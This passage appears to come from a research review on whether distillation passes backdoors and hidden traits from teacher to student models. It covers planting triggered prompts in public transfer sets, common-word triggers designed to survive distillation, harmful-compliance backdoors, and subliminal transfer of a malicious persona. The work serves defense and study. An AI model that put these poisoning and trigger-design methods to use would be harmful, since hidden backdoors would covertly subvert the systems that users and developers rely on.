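In these experiments, the trigger was rare or absent in the transfer set. The sampling argument does not establish whether a student can learn a backdoor from about ten triggered examples. Sumit and colleagues provide some evidence on this by deliberately including triggered prompts in the transfer set.

The teachers were Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models with 3 or 4 billion parameters, all trained to have the "tq" backdoor. Each was distilled into a student from the same family with 0.5 or 1 billion parameters. Half of the teachers learned the backdoor with "tq" at the end of the instruction, and the other half with it at a random point between words. There were 18 teachers, three for each combination of model family and trigger position. Every student trained on its teacher's answers to 3,000 Dolly prompts, 150 of which contained "tq" in the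 main experiment.

To tell a student that has learned the trigger from one that refuses after any odd string, Sumit and colleagues measure what they call selectivity. If A is the refusal rate with "tq" and C₁ to C₆ are the refusal rates with six other two-letter strings, then selectivity is

S = A − (C₁ + … + C₆)/6.

Qwen teachers with randomly placed triggers refused 96% of the time on "tq" and 51% on the other strings, so their selectivity S, the difference between the two rates, was 0.45. Their students refused 16% of the time on "tq" and 19% on the other strings, so S = −0.03. These students refuse more often than a clean model would, but "tq" has no special effect on them. A model that refuses after every string would also have a selectivity near zero, so interpreting S requires the refusal rates as well.

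When none of the 3,000 prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family and for both positions, and the students refused at most 2.4% of prompts with "tq". The 2.4% figure comes from the Qwen students with randomly placed triggers. Their teachers refused 2.2% of plain requests, so a few dozen of the 3,000 answers were probably stray refusals. The students seem to have learned to refuse occasionally whether or not the prompt contained the trigger, since they also refused 2.8% of prompts with other strings and 1.5% of prompts with none.

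For Qwen, Sumit and colleagues also varied the number of triggered prompts. With "tq" at the end of the instruction, the students refused this often:

| Triggered prompts out of 3,000 | With "tq" | With other strings | With no string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 7.0% | 6.3% | 4.2% |
| 150 | 95.0% | 43.7% | 4.5% |
| 300 | 97.9% | 44.4% | 1.5% |

The students learned the backdoor somewhere between 60 and 150 triggered prompts. When the trigger was instead a whole sentence, "Please keep in mind the current regulatory climate," it already caused 33% refusals after 60 prompts and 96% after 150, although by then the students also refused 56% of requests that ended in some other added sentence. When "tq" appeared at random points in the instruction, the students never learned to distinguish it from other strings. After 300 triggered prompts, they refused 35% of the time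 on "tq" and 34% on other strings.

So ten examples would probably not have been enough for this student. It's harder to say how the threshold changes with the size of the transfer set, because 60 prompts out of 3,000 is also 2%, and 150 is 5%. In a transfer set of a million, an attacker would need tens of thousands of triggered prompts if the share matters, but only about a hundred if the number matters. Sumit and colleagues cite earlier work on poisoned training data that suggests the number matters, which is the safer assumption for a defender. Even then, a trigger that occurs in one in a million ordinary inputs would take a hundred million queries to appear a hundred times, unless someone had planted it. But the threshold comes from a single small model, and larger students may need fewer examples.

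### Learning the backdoor without the teacher

Sumit and colleagues also trained students with no teacher at all. These students saw the same 3,000 prompts, but with Dolly's human-written answers to the plain ones and the fixed refusal on the 150 triggered ones. The average selectivities were:

| Family and position of "tq" | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
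| Qwen, at the end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, at the end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, at the end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |
| Qwen, random | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Llama, random | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Gemma, random | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |

With "tq" at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well from the 150 examples alone as from a backdoored teacher. The teacher's selectivity made little difference. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.61 across the three Llama teachers, but their students all scored about 0.91.

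The data also determined where in the instruction the trigger worked. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger "tq" at the end of the instruction still refused 44 to 89% of the time when it came in the middle. Their students and the Gemma students trained without a teacher refused only 10 to 14% of the time with the trigger in that position.

The teacher mattered more where the backdoor was harder to learn. Qwen students without a teacher refused about 10% of the time when "tq" came at the end of the prompt. Students trained on the teacher's text refused 62% of the time, and those that also learned to match its probabilities refused 95% of the time. The triggered examples were the same with and without the teacher's text, so the increase from 10% to 62% must come from the other 2,850 answers, which are ordinary. Sumit and colleagues suggest that text from a model of the same family is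 easier for a student to fit than human writing, which may leave more capacity for the few triggered examples. If so, a teacher's answers can help a student learn a backdoor even when they contain no trace of it.

For naive triggers, then, whether a student acquires the backdoor depends on who controls the transfer set. When the set contained no triggered prompts, no student treated "tq" differently from other strings, even if the teacher had a working backdoor. When it contained 150 triggered prompts, some students acquired the backdoor without a backdoored teacher, so checking the teacher would not have protected them.

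Planting triggered prompts in a public source is also fairly easy. Each can be an ordinary request with two extra letters, because the suspect model will refuse it when the defender queries the model. The defender can't filter these prompts out without knowing the trigger.

The students in this study scored lower than their teachers on MMLU, by 13 points for Llama and 18 to 19 points for Gemma. Gemma students scored the same whether or not their prompts contained triggers, so the loss seems to come from the students' smaller size. In a single run, a Llama student as large as its teacher scored 58.1%, about the same as the teachers' average of 57.7%.

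### Image classifiers and the choice of images

Distillation on suitable clean images also removes naive backdoors from image classifiers. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested four standard triggers (a small patch, a faint overlay, a reflection and a slight warping of the image) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The triggers worked on 96 to 99.98% of images for the teachers but less than 1% for the students, even though the students learned to match the teachers' probabilities, softened at a temperature of 4.

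These students were 5 to 7 points less accurate than their teachers, but they were also smaller networks. They scored within about half a point of students trained by a clean teacher, so the backdoor itself accounted for almost none of the gap. Lee and colleagues present these results as background to their own attack, which survives distillation because its trigger resembles patterns common in clean images.

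In an earlier study, the result depended heavily on which images were used for distillation. Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, planted ten different backdoors in classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. When students trained on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, the triggers worked on 0 to 11% of images. Part of this is probably ordinary error, since a student that misclassifies a quarter of all images will sometimes pick the attacker's category by accident.

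Hong and colleagues then tried three distillation methods that don't need the teacher's training images. Depending on the method, between three and eight of the ten triggers still worked more than 90% of the time in the student.

One of these methods trains another network to generate images on which the teacher and the student disagree as much as possible, then trains the student on those images. This is a sensible way to find what the student has yet to learn, but it can also find the backdoor. While the student is clean, an image containing something like the trigger causes a very large disagreement, so training pushes the generator toward such images. A trigger made of a grid pattern in the corner of the image worked 96.9% of the time in a student trained this way, compared with 4.3% in a student of the same teacher trained on clean images.

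Another method uses patches from a single large photograph, so the images don't come from the teacher. Even so, the grid pattern worked 99.6% of the time in the student, and a watermark trigger worked 100% of the time. Hong and colleagues suspect that unfamiliar images activate some of the same neurons as the trigger. To test this, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the teacher's outputs on triggered images from its outputs on clean ones. The classifier mislabeled the patches as triggered more often for the watermark, which carried over to students, than for a trigger that didn't carry over. The same test on generated images was inconclusive.

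A transfer set without triggers can therefore still reveal the backdoor through the teacher's probabilities if its inputs are very unlike ordinary ones. The sampling argument doesn't cover this case because it requires hard labels and inputs drawn from the ordinary distribution.

Distillation on clean images was the safest option here, but the students were only 69 to 79% accurate, which is 13 to 22 points below their teachers. For seven of the ten teachers, students trained on generated images were more accurate than those trained on clean ones, and the backdoor survived in several of these more accurate students. A defender who compared the students by accuracy alone would have picked some of the backdoored ones. Hong and colleagues also added a defense to the generator method that lowered the attack success rates to between 0 and 33%. For six of the ten backdoors, the rate was still higher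 than with clean images.

### Copying the inside of the network

A defender who has the suspect model's weights can train the student to copy the teacher's internal activity as well as its outputs. This takes fewer images, because each one provides thousands of values to match, but the backdoor can also transfer to the student through the copied activity.

In 2023, Xu, Tao and colleagues, in *MEDIC*, trained a fresh network with the same architecture as the teacher, so that each neuron had a counterpart to copy. When the student copied all neurons equally, the triggers still worked 36% of the time on average, even though the student had trained only on clean images. Xu and colleagues therefore made the student copy only the neurons that matter for the image at hand. Besides the usual classification error, their method minimizes the average over clean images x of

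Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · ((aᵢ(x) − bᵢ(x))/σᵢ)²

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the activities of neuron i in the teacher and the student, and σᵢ is the amount by which aᵢ normally varies. The weight wᵢ(x) is large only if the neuron's activity on this image is unusual and also has a large effect on the classification. A neuron that serves only the backdoor gets little weight on clean images, so the student has no reason to reproduce it. A neuron that serves both purposes gets copied for its ordinary role, which is an advantage over deleting it.

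Across nine attacks, distillation reduced the average attack success rate to 8.5% and lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 it needed only 5% of the data. It was least effective against a backdoor triggered by a photo filter, which still worked 17.8% of the time.

In a later study, *Robust Knowledge Distillation Based on Feature Variance Against Backdoored Teacher Model*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) also trained students to copy their teachers' internal activity, but most of the students were smaller than their teachers. They first distilled without any defense. A backdoor not designed to survive distillation worked on 6 to 24% of triggered images in the students, which were 1 to 5 points less accurate than their teachers. Two attacks designed to carry over to new models had much higher success rates in the students, mostly above 70%.

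Chen and colleagues then added a cleaning step. They had noticed that internal activity varies at least 30% more in backdoored networks than in clean ones, so they adjusted the teacher's activity to reduce this variance before the student copied it. In their main tests, this lowered the success rate of both attacks to about 10% or less, but accuracy was 3 to 4 points lower than with ordinary distillation.

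Chen and colleagues also report that students built like their teacher keep more of the backdoor. They tested one teacher design on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. After the cleaning step, one of the two attacks worked 11 to 13% of the time in students that had the same design with either fewer layers or fewer channels. It worked 3 to 4% of the time in students that had fewer of both, or a different architecture. Their explanation is that a similar student can copy its teacher more closely, including the harmful parts.

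The evidence for this is weak. With another teacher design on CIFAR-100, the same attack worked slightly more often in a student with a different architecture (10.5%) than in a smaller network of the teacher's own type (8.5%). The other attack showed no clear difference, and without the cleaning step the gap was small for both. De Muri and colleagues' Llama 2 students had the same architecture as their teachers and still lost their backdoors, though they copied only outputs. A defender would also find it hard to use the cleaning step as Chen and colleagues describe it, because they set its strength by looking for the highest accuracy and the lowest attack success rate, and measuring attack success requires knowing the trigger.

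## Backdoors that survive distillation

A student that copies its teacher's probabilities can learn a backdoor even when the trigger never appears in the transfer set. Training the student on one input also changes its answers to other inputs, mostly similar ones. If the backdoor slightly shifts the teacher's probabilities on prompts that resemble the trigger, copying those shifts also moves the student toward the hidden behavior on the trigger itself.

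A single training step shows how this works. Let f(x) be the student's output on an input x and t(x) the teacher's, each a single number such as the probability of refusing. The student takes one small step of size η to reduce the squared error, ½ Σₓ (t(x) − f(x))², over the transfer set. To first order, its output on the trigger input x* changes by

Δf(x*) ≈ η Σₓ K(x*, x) · (t(x) − f(x)).

K(x*, x) measures how much training the student on x changes its answer on x*. In a neural network, it is the inner product of the gradients of f(x*) and f(x) with respect to the student's weights. It is large when the two answers depend on the same weights in the same way, and close to zero when they depend on different weights.

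If x* is not in the transfer set, the formula does not include the teacher's output on it. Let b(x) be the backdoor's shift in the teacher's output on x. The backdoor then contributes η Σₓ K(x*, x) · b(x) to the change. If the backdoor leaves the teacher's outputs unchanged on the whole transfer set, this sum is zero at every step, as in the sampling argument. The backdoor contributes only through transfer inputs where it shifts the teacher's output and where training also affects the student's answer on the trigger.

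Suppose the transfer set has only two inputs and the outputs are probabilities of refusing:

| Input | K(x*, x) | Clean teacher | Backdoored teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, which shares a word with the trigger | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| x₂, which shares nothing with it | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The student starts with a 0.01 probability of refusing on every input, and η is 0.5. With the clean teacher, the student doesn't change. With the backdoored teacher, the student's probability of refusing on the trigger rises by 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0) = 0.016. It then refuses on the trigger 2.6% of the time instead of 1%, although it has never seen the trigger. If the backdoored teacher had also given 0.01 on x₁, the student would not have changed, even if that teacher refused on the trigger 99% of the time.

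Further steps add less and less, because the student catches up with its teacher on x₁. The effect can be large if the trigger has several parts whose effects add up. Suppose the trigger is three words, each of which alone raises the teacher's refusal rate from 1% to 7%, adding about 2 to the log-odds of refusing. A student that learns each effect separately and adds them will refuse about 80% of the time when all three words appear.

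In practice, distillation usually minimizes a difference between probability distributions rather than a squared error, and a similar formula gives the change in the student's logits. Because K changes as the student trains, the formula explains how a backdoor can leak but does not predict how much of it will leak.

### Sampled text against output probabilities

Text sampled from the teacher contains the same shifts on average, but it is much noisier. Suppose 300 of 3,000 prompts contain one of the trigger's words, and the backdoor raises the chance of a refusal on those prompts from 0.1% to 1%. The sampled answers will then include about three extra refusals. The small student that Sumit and colleagues tested needed more than 60 triggered examples to learn its backdoor. A student that copies probabilities is trained on the raised refusal probability for all 300 prompts.

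Mansurov and colleagues compared the two methods on the same 3,000 answers to Dolly prompts. Students that copied probabilities matched those of the teacher's 1,000 likeliest tokens at each position. With the trigger made of common words, refusal rates varied widely between students (in percent):

| Student | Before distillation | Sampled text | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
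| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Gemma, 4 billion | 1.5 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 1.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |
| Average | 0.75 | 1.1 | 57.5 |

The other three triggers were naive: an invented word and two five-digit numbers. They also transferred to the students, but less strongly. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused on these triggers 6.5% to 46% of the time (22% on average), while students trained on sampled text refused at most 2.5% of the time.

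This is worse than the results for naive triggers in the previous section, where backdoors mostly vanished even though the students copied probabilities. One possible reason is that about half of these teachers' fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with a tenth for Sumit and colleagues' teachers. This heavier backdoor training may have shifted the teachers' ordinary outputs more. These teachers also refused 2 to 5.5% of prompts that had no trigger.

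A second transfer set, whose prompts only asked the teacher to continue a list of numbers, gives some support to the idea that a leak depends on how closely the inputs resemble the trigger. Among students that copied the teacher's probabilities on these prompts, the two numeric triggers now worked best, at 15% and 12% on average, and the common-word trigger worked worst, at 5%. However, much of that gap comes from one Gemma student that refused 35% of the time on one of the numeric triggers, and most of the study's results come from a single training run.

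The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, but the students refused in their own words and sometimes made up a reason. No student ever repeated the fixed sentence in full, so a test that searched for it would have given every student an attack success rate of zero. When one student was asked for the five best countries to visit, with the trigger "19152" in the middle of the request, it replied that the year seemed to contain a typo. A defender could easily mistake such an answer for ordinary caution about a garbled prompt.

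Sampled text may have left a trace of the backdoor as well. Mansurov and colleagues measured the probability that the students assigned to the fixed sentence on triggered prompts. For the larger Gemma student, the typical probability per token was 4% before distillation, 25% after training on sampled text, and 56% after copying the teacher's probabilities. Some of the rise may come from training on answers to Dolly prompts from any teacher, since this measurement had no clean teacher for comparison.

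### Why broad knowledge passes more easily

In the same study, Mansurov and colleagues gave some teachers a different hidden property by training them on exam questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) or ARC-Challenge (school-level science). They distilled these teachers on the same two kinds of prompts, Dolly requests and number lists, using sampled text or probabilities. None of this material contained exam questions, but the students' average scores rose on both exams in all four cases.

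On GPQA, students gained 4.8 points on average from Dolly prompts, whether they trained on text or copied the teacher's probabilities. They gained 3.2 points from training on teacher-written number lists and 1.9 from copying the teacher's probabilities on those lists. The test has only 198 questions, so 3 points is about six questions. A small Qwen student whose teacher had never trained on the exam also gained 2 points from number lists.

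The ARC results are clearer for that student. Its score rose 6.3 points after training on number lists from an exam-trained teacher and fell 2.6 points after training on lists from an ordinary teacher. The Gemma students' ARC scores barely changed, perhaps because they were already high. Teachers and students belonged to the same model family, and some began from the same weights, which can affect this kind of transfer.

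The update formula suggests why exam knowledge passes through sampled text but the backdoor does not. Training on an exam changes the teacher's outputs slightly on a great many inputs, so almost every term in the sum contributes, and sampling noise averages out over that many terms. If the probability of a token rises from 0.5% to 1% at 100,000 positions, the token appears about 1,000 times instead of 500, far more than chance would explain. With the same rise at only 100 positions, the expected count goes from 0.5 to 1, which gives the student almost no signal. A backdoor is more like the second case, because it mainly affects the start of an answer to the few prompts that resemble the trigger.

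Students trained on sampled Dolly answers gained as much exam knowledge as those that copied probabilities but learned hardly any of the backdoor, which is good for a defender.

### Triggers made for the transfer set

De Muri and colleagues designed the common-word trigger to exploit this kind of leak. Each word is common in the transfer set, which gives the student many chances to learn the backdoor. The words seldom occur together, so the full trigger is rare enough to escape notice. The attacker never touches the transfer set but has to guess which one the defender will use. Guessing is often feasible because many people distill on the same few public collections.

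In the main experiments, a Llama 3.1 teacher with 8 billion parameters taught a Llama 3.2 student with 3 billion, which copied its probabilities. One backdoor made the model help with harmful requests, and another made it answer in French. The table shows how often the trigger worked in the student, in percent, depending on which collections the attacker had planned for and which one the defender used:

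| Hidden behavior | Attacker planned for | Defender used Alpaca | Defender used ShareGPT | Defender used CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | Alpaca | 23.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Harmful help | Alpaca, ShareGPT | 13.8 | 37.7 | 11.8 |
| Harmful help | all three | 16.9 | 59.9 | 36.9 |
| French | Alpaca | 62.8 | 13.4 | 50.2 |
| French | Alpaca, ShareGPT | 55.7 | 49.2 | 59.4 |
| French | all three | 31.1 | 67.9 | 64.0 |

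Without the trigger, the students gave harmful help 2 to 9% of the time and answered in French 2 to 4% of the time.

The attack usually worked much better when the attacker correctly guessed which dataset the defender would use. When the attacker had planned only for Alpaca and the defender used ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the rate of helping with harmful requests fell from 23.9% to 7.8%, no higher than the 9% for students of a clean teacher without any trigger. But a wrong guess didn't always protect the defender. The French backdoor planned for Alpaca still worked half the time after distillation on programming tasks.

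Planning for several collections made the attack work more widely, but somewhat less well on Alpaca. The result on ShareGPT jumped to 59.9% after the attacker also planned for CodeAlpaca. One likely reason is that the triggers for these two collections share a word that occurs often in both collections.

De Muri and colleagues also tested directly whether the leak comes from the trigger's separate words. They removed every Alpaca instruction that contained any of these words, then gradually put the instructions back. The student's backdoor became stronger as they did so. Most of the increase came from instructions with exactly one of the words, which are by far the most numerous.

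However, all three trigger words occur together in 128 of Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. These instructions may have contributed to the Alpaca results, because Sumit and colleagues' small student learned its backdoor from a similar number, although in a much smaller transfer set. The triggers chosen for ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca never occur in full in those collections.

The trigger's success also depended on the learning rate. In the French experiment on Alpaca, the trigger worked 28% of the time at the lowest rate and 77% at the highest. But the highest rate reduced the student's MMLU score from 61% to 40%, so a careful defender would probably not have used it.

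### When the student writes the answers

In on-policy distillation, the student, not the teacher, writes the answers. The teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token, and the student adjusts its own to match. This lets the teacher correct the mistakes the student makes. The method has become common for improving language models after their general training.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, found that it also passes on backdoors very efficiently when a few prompts contain the trigger. Their main backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. With the trigger in 0.5% of prompts, it worked 32 to 72% of the time in students from four teacher–student pairs. The researchers also compared distillation methods using a Llama 3.2 teacher and student of the same size, with the trigger in 2% of prompts:

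| Method | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% | 15.8% |
| Sampled text | 56.7% | 6.7% |
| Probabilities on the teacher's text | 61.7% | 8.3% |
| The same, with the on-policy loss | 53.3% | 16.7% |

The last row uses the same loss as on-policy distillation, which suggests that the important difference is who writes the text. One plausible explanation is that the student's own answers to triggered prompts begin with refusals, and at each point in a refusal the teacher's probabilities favor turning toward helping. The teacher's own text never includes these refusals. The backdoor still got through when Fu and colleagues discarded all the students' harmful answers before training, so the students did not need to produce such answers first.

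Distilling on sampled text did almost as badly here as distilling on probabilities, which fits the update formula. Once the trigger is in the transfer set, the teacher's text shows the hidden behavior, so the student can learn it directly without relying on small shifts.

Fu and colleagues also worked out what a single on-policy step does. For each token v, let δ(v) be the logarithm of the teacher's probability with the trigger divided by its probability without it. Compared with a clean prompt, the trigger adds a push on the student's logit for v proportional to

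p(v) · (δ(v) − δ̄),

where p(v) is the student's own probability for the token and δ̄ is the average of δ over the student's probabilities. Tokens that the trigger makes the teacher favor more than average go up, and the others go down. The push is weak on tokens the student would hardly ever write, even if the teacher strongly favors them.

To check that these differences carry the backdoor, the researchers trained the student on a blend of the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger. Because both versions of a prompt had the same target, adding the trigger had almost no effect on the student. In another test, they kept the differences but swapped them between the two versions in half of the prompt pairs. The trigger's effect shrank, and in some models it reversed.

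In one defense, the defender replaces unusual words in each prompt with synonyms and gets the teacher's probabilities for both versions. Where the two differ by more than a set threshold, the student learns from the probabilities for the version with the replacements. This reduced the attack success rate from 89.2% to 15.0%. The defense depends on the trigger being an uncommon word, so a trigger built from common words would probably get past it. The researchers chose the threshold partly by how well it suppressed the backdoor, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure.

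### Attacks on image classifiers

Researchers have been building image backdoors to survive distillation since 2021. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ADBA (anti-distillation backdoor attack, 2021) as the first. Using distillation as a defense assumes that the attacker chose the backdoor without considering distillation, which is not true of ADBA. It also assumes that clean images lack the trigger, but *INK* (2023) uses features that occur naturally in images as its trigger.

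With their attack SCAR, Chen, Li and colleagues showed that a teacher can behave well on the trigger and still have a student that doesn't. The trigger worked less than 2.2% of the time in their teachers but 53 to 99.9% of the time in the students. This held for three distillation methods and three student designs, all with clean images. A defender could test such a teacher on the trigger itself and find nothing wrong.

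*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) suggests that a trigger may work in a student that hasn't inherited a backdoor from its teacher, because some image patterns fool even ordinary classifiers with no backdoor. Wang and Zhao rebuilt the ADBA attack and added its trigger to images given to clean CIFAR-10 classifiers. The trigger worked about 94% of the time in the clean teacher and 85 to 97% of the time in its students. After they weakened the pattern until it no longer fooled a clean teacher, the full attack succeeded only 7 to 19% of the time in students.

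On larger images, their version of the ADBA trigger didn't fool clean models, but the attack cut the teacher's accuracy from 74% to 27%, which any defender would notice.

They found something similar with a simplified version of SCAR. The trigger worked more than half the time in students only when it was strong enough to fool a clean teacher on most images. So the SCAR teacher may be unusual in having learned to resist a pattern that fools most other networks. The student doesn't learn this resistance from clean images. A student distilled from a clean teacher would also be fooled, so in that sense the SCAR student has not inherited a backdoor. The sampling argument doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't guarantee that the student classifies images with the trigger correctly.

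Chen, Li and colleagues also tested a simpler version of their attack without a simulated student. With the most dissimilar student design, it worked 31% of the time under ordinary distillation, compared with 86% for the full attack. Preparing the attack with a simulated student therefore seems to do more than hide a pattern that would fool any network. When they replaced the prepared pattern with a plain white patch, even the full attack worked only 1 to 2% of the time.

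Wang and Zhao then built a backdoor whose trigger has almost no effect on clean models. The backdoor worked 61 to 99.9% of the time in CIFAR-10 students trained on clean images, and the teacher lost less than 3 points of accuracy. This attack violates the assumption that a backdoor doesn't change the teacher's ordinary outputs. When they planted the backdoor with more abrupt training, it worked every time in the teacher but only about 4% of the time in students. They suggest that gentler training mixes the backdoor into the teacher's outputs on clean images, whereas abrupt training keeps it separate. This explanation fits the update formula, but they inferred the difference in outputs from the students' behavior.

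Even a plain white square, the standard example of a naive trigger, worked 75 to 91% of the time in students when planted this way. So whether a backdoor survives depends on how the attacker trained the teacher as well as on the trigger. A defender who recognizes a trigger as naive can't conclude that distillation will remove the backdoor.

### What a defender can change

For language models, training on sampled text instead of probabilities has the best experimental support. It suppressed all four triggers in Mansurov and colleagues' tests, including one made to survive distillation, but those tests used only 3,000 prompts and small models. Sampling noise shrinks with more text, so a student trained on millions of answers might pick up shifts that a student trained on 3,000 misses. None of these experiments measured how quickly the protection weakens as the amount of text grows. Fu and colleagues'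 results show that the protection mostly fails if someone has put triggered prompts into the transfer set.

Always choosing the teacher's most likely token would meet the hard-label condition of the sampling argument and might protect the student better than random sampling. The comparison between sampled text and probabilities did not test this method separately.

With image classifiers, a defender can reduce the influence of the teacher's small probabilities by lowering the temperature. Suppose a backdoor in a two-class model raises the probability of the attacker's class on an ordinary image from 0.01% to 0.1%. At temperature 1, these probabilities differ by 0.09 percentage points. At temperature 5, they become 13.7% and 20.1%, which differ by 6.4 points. In Wang and Zhao's tests, their backdoor worked 21% of the time in students distilled at temperature 1 and 96% at temperature 3, while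 accuracy differed by less than a percentage point.

A defender who has correct labels for the images can also give them more weight in training. The backdoor worked 18.5% of the time when the teacher's outputs had a tenth of the weight and the true labels had the rest, and 99.5% of the time when the weights were reversed. The student trained mostly on labels was also 2 points more accurate, so this defender may not have needed the teacher.

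Researchers have only partly tested unpredictable transfer sets as a defense. De Muri and colleagues found that a backdoor can weaken considerably when the attacker guesses the transfer set wrong, but their defender always used a well-known public collection. An attacker would find it harder to plan for prompts that the defender wrote or gathered privately. Still, the attacker doesn't need to guess exactly, because common English words appear often in almost any English collection. A narrow transfer set gives the trigger's words fewer chances to appear. After distillation on mathematics problems, the French backdoors planned for other collections worked at most 11% of the time, though few defenders want a student distilled only on mathematics.

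For images, changing the transfer set did not help. Wang and Zhao distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher on a dataset with the same ten categories but many images from a different source. Their backdoor still worked nearly every time in the students, which were also less accurate.

In several of these studies, using a student with a different architecture from the teacher's did not reliably protect against backdoors. K depends on the student, so a different student could in principle generalize differently from the transfer set, but any student that understands language will treat two prompts with the same words as related. When De Muri and colleagues distilled a Llama 2 teacher into a Mistral model, the French backdoor worked 68.6% of the time, more often than in their Llama 3 student on the same collection. With the harmful-help backdoor, the Mistral student no longer responded to the trigger, but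 it still complied with about 21% of harmful requests, with or without the trigger.

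## Traits passed on through unrelated data

The leaks described so far came mostly through prompts that shared something with the trigger, but a student can also pick up a trait from unrelated data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, which they called subliminal learning, in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. In one experiment, a language model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too.

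The teacher in such an experiment is usually an ordinary model with an added instruction, such as "You love owls. You think about owls all the time." The teacher continues short lists of numbers, and a filter discards every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction and trains on the remaining answers. A control student trains on lists that the model wrote without the instruction. Both students then answer neutral questions about their favorite animal.

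Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) replicated the effect on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They trained each student model on 10,000 lists. When they also tested preferences for politicians, a Qwen control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. A simple classifier could barely tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists, scoring 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing.

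The effect also varies unpredictably across traits and models. Qwen students whose teachers favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Gemma students showed a weaker effect than Qwen students, and Ministral students showed almost none. Students can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 favorite colors and found that preference for a related color sometimes increased more than preference for the teacher's own, so a test for one exact trait can miss what the student learned.

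Traits passed on this way can be harmful. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a malicious persona wrote lists of numbers. A Qwen student trained on them gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time, up from 0% before training. A Llama student stayed below 1%.

Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, which has a different base (the model that fine-tuning starts from). Liu, Dong and colleagues tested this with three model families. They gave each student the 10,000 lists, out of 40,000, that by the student's own probabilities favored the trait most. The students then named owls as their favorite animal this often, in percent:

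| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama | 1.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma | 2.1 | 0.8 | 29.3 |

Before training, the Qwen and Llama models named owls about 1% of the time, so little or nothing crossed from one family to another.

### The theorem for a shared start

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. Suppose the teacher and the student start from the same weights θ₀, and training moves the teacher a small distance Δ. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the transfer set with respect to its weights, taken at θ₀. To first order, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights move by

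δ = η JᵀJΔ.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in this form. The inner product of the two movements is then

Δ·δ = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's, whatever inputs the transfer set contains. The product is zero only if the teacher's step has no first-order effect on any output in the transfer set.

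If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss L, so that Δ = −α∇L, the student's step changes L by about −(η/α)‖JΔ‖². The student therefore gets slightly better at the teacher's task, or at worst no better, even if it is trained only on numbers.

The proof fails if the student starts from different parameters than the teacher. The student's derivatives J_S then differ from the teacher's J_T, and the teacher's movement Δ contributes the term η ΔᵀJ_SᵀJ_TΔ to the inner product. This term can be positive or negative.

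The theorem covers only a single small step, and real students take thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps in a small digit classifier with three extra outputs that have no meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to copy the three extra outputs on images of random noise, yet it ended up classifying 55% of digits correctly. Its steps pointed toward better digit classification 78% of the time, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075 (0 is a right angle and 1 is the same direction). When they removed this small component from the steps, the student copied the extra outputs just as well, but its digit accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance.

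### Moving toward the teacher without learning the backdoor

A student can move toward its teacher overall without acquiring behavior tied to one trigger. Suppose a model has just two weights and planting a backdoor shifts them by Δ = (0.3, 0.1). Outputs on the transfer set depend only on the first weight, so J = (1, 0), and with η = 1 the student moves by (0.3, 0). The inner product of the two shifts is 0.09, which is positive as the theorem requires. Now suppose the log-odds of refusing on the trigger change by 4 times the shift in the second weight minus the shift in the first. The teacher's log-odds rise by 0.1, but the student's fall by 0.3, so the student becomes less likely to refuse on the trigger.

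The guarantee about the loss L doesn't help here either, because L averages over all the teacher's training data. Nine-tenths of the examples that Sumit and colleagues used to plant "tq" were ordinary requests, so a student could lower L by improving on those alone. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* that closeness in weights does not directly show how training on one output changes another.

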